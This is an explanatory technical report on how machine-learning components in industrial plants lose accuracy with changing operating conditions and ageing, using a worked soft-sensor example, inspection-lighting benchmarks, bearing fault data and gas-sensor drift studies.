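# How Machine-Learning Components in Industrial Systems Change with Environment and Age, and How to Explain It to Operators and Regulators

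## What a learned component is and what can change around it

Refineries, cement works, power stations and assembly lines run machine-learning models within the production process. Such a model is a *learned component*, a part of an industrial system whose input-output rule is fitted to data rather than written by a programmer. The rule reflects how the plant ran while engineers collected the data. Afterwards, the *operating conditions* (physical and production circumstances such as temperature, humidity, light, load, product and raw material) keep varying, and the sensors and machines around the component age. The component can then lose accuracy even though nobody has changed its code.

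Learned components have four typical uses in industrial systems. A *soft sensor* estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from others that are easy to measure. A camera inspection system sorts images of parts on a production line into acceptable and defective. A gas detection model identifies a gas, or estimates its concentration, from the electrical signals of several sensing elements. A fault prediction model uses vibration, temperature and similar readings from a machine to estimate whether, or when, the machine will break down.

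Plants use soft sensors because some of their most important measurements are delayed. Thermometers and flow meters give immediate readings, but measuring composition and viscosity requires a sample and a slow analysis (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, 2022). *An Algorithm for Soft Sensor Development for a Class of Processes* (Stanišić, Mejić and colleagues, 2024) reports that laboratory analyses are usually an hour to a few hours apart. Between analyses, a plant may make product below the target limits, which it must discard or treat again, or product above them, which it can sell but which took more energy to make than necessary.

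### From recorded data to a frozen model

Kubosawa and colleagues follow an earlier review, *Data-driven Soft Sensors in the Process Industry* (Kadlec, Gabrys and Strandt, 2009), in separating model-driven soft sensors from data-driven ones. Model-driven soft sensors use equations from physics and chemistry, while engineers build data-driven ones statistically from the plant's own records. Only the data-driven kind is a learned component as the term is used here. According to *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), it is attractive for plants that record a lot of operating data but have no adequate physical model.

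The work starts with training data, which are pairs of inputs and correct outputs from the same moment. The correct outputs come from *reference measurements*, trusted measurements such as laboratory samples, which are scarce. Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, used records from a column that separates light hydrocarbons at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. More than two years of production gave them 32,061 readings from the online instruments and 181 laboratory values, fewer than two a week. Training data also depend on someone's decision about what counts as normal operation. Mojto and colleagues discarded 1,207 readings taken during a shutdown, after checking with the unit's operators.

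Next, the engineers choose a form for the rule. The simplest is a weighted sum of the inputs *m*₁ to *m*ₙ:

ŷ = a₀ + a₁m₁ + … + aₙmₙ

Here ŷ is the estimate and the numbers a₀ to aₙ are the *parameters*. Fitting means finding the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared differences between estimates and laboratory values. A neural network has a far more flexible form and many more parameters, but its makers also fit it by reducing an error on recorded examples.

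A rule can match its training data well and still do badly on other data, so engineers hold some data back and measure the error there. That error can depend on how they divide the data. Mojto and colleagues trained on the earlier half of the record and tested on the later half, which imitates a component that keeps running without adjustment. They also divided the record at random, 50 times. A random division tends to put samples from every season and every feedstock on both sides, so it can hide a loss of accuracy that the division by date would expose.

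If the test satisfies them, the engineers install the rule. It is then usually a *frozen model*, a learned component whose parameters do not change after deployment. Some plants let software slightly adjust the constant term a₀ when a laboratory value disagrees with the estimate, but it helps to understand the plain frozen model first. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual result of learning from a batch of historical data as a model that "reflects the world as it was when the model was formed".

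### A distillation column as the running example

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Heat at the bottom drives vapour upwards, a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, and the substances that boil at lower temperatures collect there as product. A little of the heavier material always comes along. Take an invented plant, with invented figures throughout, that wants to know how much. Its soft sensor estimates the percentage of heavy impurity in the product from one temperature T, in degrees Celsius, near the top of the column:

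estimate = 1.0 + 0.20 × (T − 90)

At 90 °C the estimate is 1.0 percent, and each further degree adds 0.20 percentage points. The limit for the product is 2.0 percent, which the estimate reaches at 95 °C. A laboratory sample provides the reference measurement every 8 hours. The engineers trained the model on summer data only and then froze it.

The slope is upward because, as Kubosawa and colleagues note, a cooler column top at constant pressure means a purer low-boiling product, so a warmer top means more of the heavy substance. Estimating composition from temperature is also common practice for such columns because composition analysers are expensive and slow, as *Inferential Composition Control of a Distillation Column Using Active Disturbance Rejection Control* notes. The Slovnaft refinery uses a real counterpart to the invented formula in another of its units, where it estimates the quality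 of a gasoil product as a constant plus one coefficient times a single corrected temperature. Laboratory values for that product come about once a day, according to *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (2023).

### From physical state to action

The formula is one link in a chain. The physical state of the column affects a sensor, the sensor's signal becomes the model's input, the model computes an output, and an operator or a controller acts on that output, for instance by sending more condensed liquid back down the column. Every link can change while the parameters 1.0, 0.20 and 90 stay the same.

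| Link | In the example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | Composition, pressure and temperature inside the column | Feed, heating, weather, worn pumps and valves |
| Sensor | Thermometer near the top | *Sensor drift*, a gradual change in what it reports for the same temperature |
| Input | The number T | Averaging, scaling, late or wrongly timed readings |
| Model | The formula | Nothing in the parameters, only how well they fit the plant |
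| Output | Estimated percentage of impurity | The product limit, or the laboratory method that defines the correct value |
| Action | More or less cooling liquid | A sticking valve, a new operating practice |

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of faults in systems that couple computing to physical processes, describes a similar chain with one mathematical function each for the plant, measurement and control. A fault can enter through any of the functions, the signals between them, or their timing. The chain is also a loop, because the action alters the physical state and therefore the next input. Once operators run the column using the estimate instead of laboratory samples, it may settle at temperatures it seldom held before, so installing the component can by itself change the data it receives.

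### Input shift and relation shift

For a learned component, changes anywhere in the chain matter in two ways. Some alter how often the various inputs turn up. Others alter which output is correct for a given input. Write X for the input and Y for the correct output. Then P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y|X) is the distribution of correct outputs for a given input, and the joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of each pair:

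P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

*Drift* is any change, after training, in the distribution of the component's inputs X or in how they relate to the quantity Y it predicts, that is, any change in P(X,Y). In an *input shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the column runs at 93 °C more often than before, but 93 °C still goes with the same impurity. In a *relation shift*, P(Y|X) changes. For example, 93 °C now goes with a different impurity, whether or not the column runs at that temperature more often.

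In a hypothetical example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes products a and b in equal numbers, and 10 percent of each is defective. The factory then improves product a, cutting its defect rate to 5 percent, and the overall defect rate falls from 10 to 7.5 percent. This is a relation shift, because the chance of a defect given product a has changed while the distribution of inputs (which product is on the line) has not. To extend their example, if the factory then moved to 80 percent b without changing either product, the overall rate would rise to 9 percent through an input shift alone. Someone who watched only the overall rate would see it fall and then rise, but could not tell which kind of shift caused each change.

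An input shift can cause errors even when the true relation has not changed, because the fitted rule may not match that relation everywhere. For example, a straight line can follow a gently curved relation closely over the range of the training data but diverge widely from it outside that range. Kubosawa and colleagues warn that purely statistical soft sensors can be very inaccurate in situations absent from the records.

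Which kind of shift an engineer sees depends, moreover, on what the model receives as input. Pressure is the obvious case in distillation. A mixture boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure, so in the invented column, where T is the only input, a rise in pressure means that the same T goes with a different composition. That is a relation shift. If the model received pressure as well, the same event would be a change in the inputs, and the relation could stay as it was. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, likewise mention hidden variables, which nobody measures directly, as a possible cause of drift. The Slovnaft gasoil sensor brings pressure in through a *pressure-compensated temperature*, or PCT:

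PCT = 1 / [(R/H) × ln(p/p₀) + 1/T]

In this formula, T is the absolute temperature, p the pressure, p₀ a reference pressure, H the heat of vaporisation and R the gas constant. At the reference pressure, the logarithm is zero, so PCT equals T. Above it, PCT is lower than T, which offsets the higher boiling point.

The correction did not cover everything. Mojto and colleagues report that operators had good experience with the gasoil sensor until changes in feedstock and operating conditions made its estimates deviate significantly from the laboratory values. The plant's management was unsure of the cause. Either kind of shift, or both together, could explain the deviation. Researchers disagree about how often both happen at once. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) considered simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) rarer than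 either alone and too hard to solve at the time. Lu and colleagues hold that the two occur together in many real applications. Their view seems more plausible for process plants, since a new raw material can change both the temperatures at which a column runs and the composition that each temperature indicates. Even a constant offset in a thermometer changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), because it shifts every reading and so pairs each one with a different true state. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that moving all inputs in one direction can change their relation to the output.

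In fault prediction, the condition being predicted causes the input, as when a cracked bearing produces vibration. If cracks become more common but each one vibrates as before, Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the change *prior probability shift*. A given vibration then indicates a crack more often than it did, so the change also counts as a relation shift under the definitions above.

The inconsistent names in the literature are a nuisance. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found authors using different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. They proposed *covariate shift* for what this report calls input shift, and *concept shift* for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs when the distribution of inputs stays the same. The older phrase "concept drift" is still used, with several meanings. Webb and colleagues and Lu and colleagues apply it to any change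 in P(X,Y). *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, uses it for a change in P(Y|X), with or without a change in P(X). Two papers from late 2025 still differ. *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) uses the broad meaning, while *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) restricts the phrase to a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) unchanged. From here on, this report uses the phrase only in titles and when describing other people's definitions.

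### Environment and age

Input shift and relation shift describe what has changed in the data. They do not show whether the change will reverse, which is often the more pressing question for a plant. *Environmental dependence* means that accuracy varies with operating conditions and may recover when earlier conditions return. It is the reason for stating an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions for which there is evidence that the component performs as required. *Ageing* is change that accumulates with time. Sensors and machines age physically. A frozen model does not wear, but its *model age*, the time since it was last trained on then-current data, still increases.

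Webb and colleagues define two measures that help distinguish seasonal change from ageing. The *magnitude* of a drift is the distance between the data distributions at its start and end, and its *path length* is the sum of the small distances along the way. Over a full year, a purely seasonal change has a long path and a magnitude near zero, while steady ageing in one direction has a magnitude as large as its path length. These measures describe the data, and a component's error need not change with them, but errors can be compared in the same way by checking whether they return to their old size when the old conditions return.

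That check takes time. The invented column's estimator has only summer data behind it when its first winter begins, and its thermometer is by then some months older. If laboratory samples start to differ from the estimates in January, either cold weather or ageing could be the cause, and one winter's record may not be enough to tell which. A second summer would help. If the difference disappears when conditions again resemble those in the training data, the season is the more likely cause. Any difference that remains may be due to ageing, provided that the feed and the way the column is run have not changed.

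## How accuracy depends on operating conditions

If engineers fix one set of operating conditions, e, and measure a component's average error there, then repeat this for other conditions, they obtain error as a function of conditions, R(e). It is a restricted version of a standard quantity. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, define the *risk* of a model as its average loss over P(X,Y), where the loss is a penalty for a wrong output. For a camera that sorts parts, the loss could be 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one. For a soft sensor, it could be the size of the error. R(e) is the average loss over only those cases that occur under e, and the overall risk is a weighted average:

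R = w(e₁) × R(e₁) + w(e₂) × R(e₂) + …

Here w(e) is the share of cases that occur under e. Accuracy measured in a test therefore depends on the test conditions as well as on the model.

A hypothetical inspection camera near a window is right 99 percent of the time in normal light and 90 percent in low sun. If 5 percent of the test images come from low sun, its test accuracy is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 90 = 98.55 percent. In a month when 40 percent of images come from low sun, its accuracy is 0.60 × 99 + 0.40 × 90 = 95.4 percent. Errors per 10,000 parts rise from 145 to 460, although neither the model nor R(e) has changed. Low sun accounts for 50 of the 145 errors and 400 of the 460.

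A different camera that is right 98.55 percent of the time in both kinds of light would get the same score in the first test and keep it in the darker month. The first test's score alone would not distinguish the two cameras. With separate figures for each kind of light, a plant can calculate the average accuracy for its own mix of conditions. If it needs 97 percent overall, the first camera is accurate enough as long as low sun makes up no more than about 22 percent of the images.

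Accuracy also depends on the share of faulty items. Vieira and colleagues write accuracy as (1 − p) × TNR + p × TPR, where p is the share of faulty items, TNR is the fraction of sound items that the model passes, and TPR is the fraction of faulty items that it catches. If 2 percent of items are faulty, a model that passes everything is right 98 percent of the time. It therefore helps to measure missed faults and false alarms separately under each condition.

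Soft sensors have the same problem with averages. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) compares soft sensors on records from three chemical process units, including a distillation column where the sensor estimates the butane concentration at the bottom. The paper's four accuracy measures, which include the mean absolute error, each reduce a whole test record to one number, however many operating conditions the record contains.

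### Why the error changes

One reason accuracy can fall is that an input lies outside the range of the training data. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection method that illustrates this. The method turns small squares of defect-free images into lists of numbers that describe their appearance, and stores a selection of these lists. It then scores each square of a new image by its distance from the nearest stored examples, and counts squares above a threshold as defective. To set the threshold, engineers score defect-free training images that they held back, take the 95th percentile of those scores, and multiply it by a constant, with 1.3 to 1.5 working well. If the light changes, an intact surface may look unlike every stored example and exceed a threshold that suited the old light.

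When a model has several inputs, a combination of values can be missing from the training data even if each value is common there. For example, if temperature and pressure always rose and fell together in the training data, the model had no examples of low temperature at high pressure to learn from, even though the data included many examples of each.

Another cause is an influential condition that is not an input, such as pressure in the invented distillation column. In winter the pressure falls, and the same mixture boils 0.5 degrees lower, so the estimate changes by

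0.20 × (−0.5) = −0.10 percentage points

A mixture with 2.0 percent impurity was at 95.0 °C in summer but is now at 94.5 °C, so the estimate is 1.9 percent. If the operators let the column warm up until the estimate reaches the product limit of 2.0 percent, the true impurity is 2.1 percent. The error has the same size and direction at every temperature, so averaging many estimates does not remove it. A check for unusual temperatures would miss it because 94.5 °C is an ordinary summer reading. A pressure correction like the Slovnaft refinery's addresses this kind of error.

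The error can also change because a model relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer only in the training conditions. Vieira and colleagues built an artificial example with 48 simulated bearings, half of them faulty. Three features of the data indicated a fault, and another 48 only identified the individual bearings. A model using only the three fault features could not exceed an accuracy of 90.3 percent. Models tested on new samples from the training bearings exceeded that limit, which was possible only by using the identifying features, and they did worse on bearings absent from the training data. Logistic regression, which can use many features at once, scored higher than a small decision tree on the training bearings, but the tree scored higher on new bearings when there were at least four training bearings.

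Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that ordinary test scores cannot expose such a cue if it is in both the training and the test data. They instead examined a model with SHAP, a method that replaces parts of the input and measures how the output changes. The model used electric current to tell whether a small computer was running normally, had a faulty fan or had an inadequate voltage supply. The local level of the current contributed most to the model's output, so an engineer can ask what else in the plant might raise or lower that level.

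### Inspection under changed light

For years, the standard test images for industrial inspection gave little information about R(e). The survey *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) criticizes the most common collection, MVTec AD, for "Too consistent image illumination". *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) makes the broader criticism that existing collections left out differences between training and test conditions, and introduces images of aero-engine blades that include them.

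A successor to MVTec AD makes it possible to measure the effect of lighting directly. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including transparent objects and objects with extremely small defects. According to MVTec, which publishes the dataset, one hidden test set shows parts under regular lighting and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting. A difference between a model's scores on the two sets therefore cannot be due to one set having harder parts. The training images show only defect-free parts, so a model cannot do well by memorizing which parts are defective.

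Roming and colleagues compare several methods on both test sets by F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of pixels marked as defective that are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that the method marks. The table gives some of the results in percent, with regular lighting first and mixed lighting second.

| Method | Mean of eight products | Fabric | Rice | Cans |
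|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 / 3.4 | 11.5 / 9.8 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 0.3 / 0.1 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 / 8.0 | 7.6 / 1.0 | 15.0 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.1 |
| RoBiS | 51.0 / 46.5 | 87.5 / 73.4 | 63.9 / 63.2 | 1.9 / 0.8 |
| SuperADD | 57.4 / 54.4 | 88.5 / 86.1 | 73.8 / 74.3 | 11.6 / 0.4 |

SuperADD, the method with the stored examples, has the highest mean in both columns and loses only three points. Its developers multiplied the brightness of the training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2, so that the stored examples covered a wider range of exposures. *RoBiS* (2025) describes a similar step, with artificial changes to half of the training images. These steps may well have helped, but the mean is of little use to a can manufacturer, because SuperADD's score on cans still falls from poor to almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that cans are reflective, and a uniform change in brightness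 does not imitate a reflection that moves with the lamp.

Changes in lighting can also change which method performs better. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, quote results for AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defective region a method covers, averaged over a range of thresholds that allow few false alarms. With images of 256 by 256 pixels, EfficientAD beats PatchCore under regular lighting, 30.8 to 28.8 percent, but loses to it under mixed lighting, 19.2 to 26.0 percent. EfficientAD has the higher F1 score, which uses a single threshold, under both lighting conditions. A plant that compared the methods only under regular lighting could therefore choose the wrong one, depending on how it planned to set the threshold. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a larger effect for another method, MSFlow, whose AU-PRO dropped by 51.1 percent under mixed lighting.

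"Mixed lighting" is an average over several conditions. Liang and Osorio Rivera separated these conditions when testing INP-Former, a method that reconstructs the normal content of an image and treats whatever it cannot reconstruct as a defect. INP-Former summarizes the normal content in a small number of patterns, called prototypes, and they tested versions with one and six. Underexposure lowered AU-PRO by 3.1 points with one prototype and 4.7 with six, while overexposure changed it by less than half a point. Another altered lighting set-up lowered it by 4.3 and 9.3 points, respectively. The individual differences are uncertain because the results come from a single training run, with only 4 to 12 defect-free images per product in each condition.

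Their figures also show that overall performance is not always a simple average of performance in each condition. They report AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defective part a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. For the version with six prototypes, AUROC over all the lighting conditions together was 63.4 percent, slightly below its average in any single condition. An overall error rate cannot fall below the rate in every condition, because it is a weighted average of those rates. AUROC can, because the combined calculation also compares sound parts in poor light with defective parts in good light. The version with one prototype did not show the effect, which may be small. The effect is still a reason to check a single alarm threshold across all conditions together, even if the model separates good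 parts from bad ones within each.

The difficulty of MVTec AD 2 comes mostly from its products and defects, and only in small part from its lighting. The same method, retrained for each dataset, reached 99.7 percent on the older MVTec AD but only 68.2 percent on MVTec AD 2 under regular lighting.

### Bearings at new loads, and new bearings

In fault prediction, experimenters often change the speed or load of a machine between training and testing. The result depends heavily on whether they also change the physical parts. Vieira and colleagues tested this on recordings from Paderborn University, made with naturally damaged bearings under four operating conditions, which differ in settings such as speed and load. They trained a neural network on some of the bearings under three of the conditions. Then they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. They repeated this for 20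 divisions of the data and obtained these average AUROC scores, in percent:

| Test recordings | Raw vibration signal as input | Envelope spectrum as input |
|---|---|---|
| Same bearings, same conditions, new recordings | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Same bearings, new operating condition | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| New bearings | 54.3 | 77.0 |

The envelope spectrum shows how often the strength of the vibration rises and falls, which makes the repeated impacts of a damaged bearing easier to see. With either the raw signal or the envelope spectrum as input, the model's accuracy was about 12 points lower under a new operating condition than on a new recording under familiar conditions. Accuracy was lower still on new bearings, where the model did little better than guessing with the raw signal but kept much more of its accuracy with the envelope spectrum. Scores varied widely depending on how the data were divided,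 with a standard deviation of about 18 points for new bearings with the raw signal, so the averages are only a rough guide to the size of each effect.

Setting whole bearings aside for testing normally leaves fewer for training, so a lower score could come from poorer training data. That cannot explain the differences between rows in this table, because every row uses the same model, trained on the same data.

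The contrast is even sharper in recordings from Case Western Reserve University. The researchers trained a model on three recordings, one for each type of fault, all at one load. With the raw signal, it scored 100 percent on the same bearings at other loads but 63.2 percent on other bearings. The damage on those other bearings also differed in size, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, testing only at other loads would not have revealed it.

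Many researchers test this way. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight divided the recordings at random, nine divided them by operating condition, and one did not explain its method. None of the 17 that explained their method kept the training and test bearings separate, and all reported results above 97 percent. These figures are a poor guide for a plant that replaces bearings during maintenance. A model that has learned what one damaged bearing sounds like can identify that bearing again at another speed, but the plant already knows about that damage and needs the model to detect it in new bearings.

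The individual bearing is therefore another condition that varies, along with speed and load. When Vieira and colleagues trained on more bearings but kept the total number of training samples the same, accuracy on new bearings rose.

### Soft sensors in a changed process

Some of the clearest measurements for soft sensors come from using a model unchanged in a different process. *Innovative methodology for flexible monitoring of various bioprocesses* describes models that estimate glucose and lactate in a cell culture from Raman spectra, which record how the culture scatters laser light. When applied directly to cultures with a different growth medium and a different cell line, the models gave estimates that followed the right trends but were off by an average of 2.5 grams per litre for glucose and 0.8 grams per litre for lactate. The paper describes this result as promising, which it may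 be for following the course of a batch, but an operator who adds glucose to hold a set concentration also needs the level to be right. The missing pressure produced a similar offset in the column in winter, but the Raman result does not establish what caused the offset in the glucose and lactate estimates.

*Transferring Graph Neural Networks for Soft Sensor Modeling using Process Topologies* (2025) describes a soft sensor that was trained on one process and used on another without any data from the second. A model trained only on the second process needed 46 data points to become about as accurate. At one laboratory sample every 8 hours, as in the invented column, collecting that many would take just over 15 days. An unadapted model can therefore be the best one available in the first days under new conditions and still not be accurate enough to control the product.

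### How to draw up and test an operating envelope

An operating envelope uses measurements of R(e) to state where the component may run. Engineers begin by listing the conditions that could change the component's error. They need help from operators and maintenance staff, because many of these conditions are not in the model's input data. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) lists feedstock changes, equipment maintenance and control policy switches as events after which a validated soft sensor's estimates can diverge from the real process. The bearing experiments are a reason to add replacement parts to the list. No list is likely to be complete, and Bulusu considers it rarely feasible to anticipate every condition a system will meet over its lifetime.

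For each condition, the engineers choose a range, some levels within it and the largest acceptable error. They also have to decide whether that limit applies to the average or to every condition separately. The hypothetical camera meets a 97 percent requirement on average if low sun is rare enough, but if the requirement applies to each condition, low sun lies outside the envelope however rare it is.

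Engineers test operating conditions one at a time, keeping the others at their usual values. A camera is easier to test than a distillation column because someone can move a lamp and photograph the same parts again. Engineers cannot create a cold winter for the column, so they have to wait for one or search old records. Laboratory samples from the column provide only 270 reference measurements in a 90-day winter. If a refinery also switches to another crude oil every November, the cold weather and the new crude coincide, and engineers cannot tell from the records which one caused an error.

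Testing each condition separately also misses errors that arise when conditions occur together. Suppose the invented camera is right 90 percent of the time in low sun and 98 percent of the time with a new, glossier part in normal light. If glare covers most of the glossy part in low sun, accuracy could fall to 70 percent, well below the 89 percent or so that one might expect from the separate results. Bulusu describes systems that pass laboratory tests under nominal conditions but fail in the field under combinations of conditions that the tests did not include.

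The number of combinations of operating conditions grows too fast to test them all. Ten conditions at three levels each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If each needed one laboratory sample, the column's test programme would last almost 54 years at three samples a day. Even varying only light and viewing angle takes many images. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) describes a collection with ten lighting conditions and 120 images of every specimen.

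Engineers can reduce the number of tests by leaving out combinations that cannot occur and by covering every pair of settings instead of every full combination. Ten conditions at three levels contain 405 pairs of settings, and since each test run includes 45 of them, 27 well-chosen runs can cover them all. These runs may miss an error that needs three particular settings together, or one that occurs only between the chosen levels, such as an error caused by glare at a single angle of the sun. It makes sense to use some of the remaining tests for larger combinations that are common in the plant or where an error would do the most harm.

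The results should include the worst condition as well as the mean. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) partly does this for the aero-engine blades by reporting results without drift separately from the mean over three types of drift. A full table by condition is better still, because a plant can apply its own weights to it. Each figure should come with its number of test cases, because the worst of many small samples will look bad partly by chance. A combination of conditions that nobody has tested should be marked as untested, even if each condition is acceptable on its own, and should stay outside the envelope until there is evidence for it. The engineers of the invented column have only summer data, so all winter conditions are outside its envelope for now.

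## Ageing of sensors, machines and computing hardware

An operating envelope describes a plant as it was when engineers tested it. A year later, the weather, feed and pressure may be the same, but the thermometer, camera lens and bearings have aged. Physical ageing affects a frozen model mainly by changing its inputs, and sometimes by changing the plant in ways the inputs do not show.

### A thermometer that reads lower every month

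Suppose that the thermometer on the invented distillation column reads 0.1 degrees lower each month, starting in July, when the engineers froze the model. No controller acts on the estimate, so the column itself runs as before. After 12 months the thermometer reads 1.2 degrees too low, and the error in the estimate is

0.20 × (−1.2) = −0.24 percentage points

A mixture with 2.10 percent impurity is really at 95.5 °C. The thermometer shows 94.3 °C, so the formula gives 1.0 + 0.20 × 4.3 = 1.86 percent. The estimate is under the limit of 2.0 percent even though the product is over it. The estimate for this mixture had already fallen to the limit after five months. By the end of the year, any product with a true impurity of up to 2.24 percent passes.

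In winter this error adds to the one from the lower pressure. In January the thermometer contributes −0.12 points and the pressure −0.10, so the estimate is 0.22 points low. By the following July the pressure is back to normal, but the thermometer error alone makes the estimate 0.24 points low. An engineer who compared the estimates with laboratory samples only in those two months would find almost the same error and might mistake it for a fixed offset, although its cause has changed.

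A controller would make the drift harder to see. If it held the estimate at 2.0 percent, the thermometer would keep showing 95.0 °C all year while the true temperature rose to 96.2 °C and the true impurity to 2.24 percent.

### How metal-oxide gas sensors work and age

Gas sensors age in more complicated ways than the thermometer, whose error is the same at every temperature. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) describes the common metal-oxide type. A heater keeps a thin film, usually of tin dioxide, at 200 to 500 °C. Oxygen from the air settles on the hot surface and traps electrons, which raises the film's electrical resistance. The resistance in clean air is the sensor's *baseline*. Ethanol, ammonia and carbon monoxide react with this oxygen, which returns the electrons to the film and lowers the resistance. Nitrogen dioxide and ozone raise it.

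A single sensor responds to many gases, so an *electronic nose* combines several sensors, usually 4 to 16, with different oxides or operating temperatures. A classifier then learns the pattern of responses that each gas produces.

An invented example shows how ageing causes classification errors. Ammonia lowers the resistance of sensor 1 by 40 percent and that of sensor 2 by 20 percent. Ethanol does the reverse, so the classifier can identify the gas by which sensor responds more. Contamination then removes 60 percent of sensor 1's response. Ammonia now lowers the two resistances by 16 and 20 percent, so the frozen classifier reports ethanol. Ethanol lowers them by 8 and 40 percent and is still classified correctly. In a test with equal numbers of both gases, accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 percent because every ammonia sample would be misclassified. This is a relation shift, as defined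 earlier, because a pattern that used to indicate ethanol now comes from ammonia.

According to the review, this kind of contamination, which chemists call *poisoning*, is usually the main cause of long-term sensitivity loss in industrial settings. Sulphur compounds and the silicone vapours given off by sealants and lubricants bind permanently to the film, so maintenance near a detector may shorten its useful life. Heat also makes the film's grains grow over months and years, leaving less surface for the gas to react with.

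Water vapour competes with the gas for places on the sensor's surface and shifts the baseline, often by an amount that is not proportional to the humidity. Humidity varies by the hour and by the season, so the signal depends on the sensor's environment as well as its age, and a single resistance reading is not enough to separate the two effects.

The heater can age as well. Manufacturers and experimenters often set the film's temperature through the heater's voltage. At a fixed voltage V, the heating power is V²/R, where R is the heater's resistance. If R rose by 5 percent with age (an assumed figure), the heater would give almost 5 percent less heat at the same voltage. The film would run cooler, and its reactions with each gas would change even if its surface had not aged.

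Engineers commonly subtract the baseline from each reading, which removes a constant offset but cannot restore sensitivity lost to poisoning. According to the review, drift changes the sensor's whole response in a way that no single offset or scaling factor captures, and sensors in the same array can drift at different rates and in different directions. The classifier relies on the pattern across the array, so uneven drift harms it more than a change common to all the sensors.

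Drift can slow over time. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* follows the resistance of one electronic nose from 2009 to 2017. The long-term drift eventually levelled off, with clear yearly and daily cycles on top of it.

### Three years with sixteen gas sensors

Most research on correcting gas-sensor drift uses one set of recordings from the University of California San Diego. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes how the laboratory made them. An array of 16 commercial metal-oxide sensors sat in a 60-millilitre chamber. In each run, the equipment passed clean dry air over the sensors for 50 seconds, added one of six gases for 100 seconds, then flushed the chamber for 200 seconds. The gases were ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene. The laboratory completed 13,910 runs over 36 months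 and summarized each in 128 numbers, eight per sensor.

Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, used these recordings to test how ageing affects the accuracy of frozen classifiers. They trained each model on a random half of the 1,689 runs from the first 10 months, about 845 runs, and used the other half to measure accuracy before further drift. Then they tested the same models on the 12,221 runs from months 11 to 36. They repeated everything ten times with different random choices.

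They chose seven algorithms that manufacturers commonly use. Four were a decision tree, which sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs; a random forest, which averaged 100 such trees; a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between the classes; and a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar training runs. The other three were versions of a small neural network, including an ensemble of ten networks.

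Accuracy fell substantially for all of them as the time since the training period grew. The review reports that in earlier work on the same array, Vergara and colleagues, who made the recordings, saw accuracy drop from 95 percent to below 60 percent over the 36 months when they applied no correction.

Jourdan and colleagues also examined *confidence*, the probability that a classifier attaches to its own answer. Confidence is well calibrated if, among all the answers given with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent are right. Their measure was the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

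ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. If a classifier gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and 60 are right, the ECE is 30 percentage points. All the models had a low ECE on the held-back runs from the first 10 months. On the later runs the ECE rose strongly for most of them and varied more between the ten repetitions. The random forest stayed closest to its original calibration, followed by the support vector machine and the ensemble of networks.

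The way a tree calculates confidence helps to explain the difference. A decision tree assigns each new run to the end of a branch, and its confidence is the share of training runs there that belong to the predicted class. If all those training runs were ammonia, the tree predicts ammonia with 100 percent confidence, however far the sensors have drifted. The trees in a forest use different splits, and Jourdan and colleagues suggest that their predictions diverge more on drifted data, which lowers the average confidence. Falling confidence can then serve as a drift alarm, though a better-calibrated forest still loses accuracy.

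It is less clear how much of that loss came from ageing, because the mix of gases changed too. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013), the first 10 months include only 79 runs with toluene, so each model learned to recognize toluene from about 40 examples. Months 11 to 16 include none. In months 17 to 20, toluene makes up 467 of 2,300 runs, about one in five. A model that never learned to recognize toluene would lose about 20 points of accuracy in those months even if the sensors had not aged any further. The review mentions a similar problem with the gas concentrations, which also differ from batch to batch. Both problems make the fall in accuracy an unreliable measure of how fast the sensors aged, though neither makes it likely that the sensors stayed stable.

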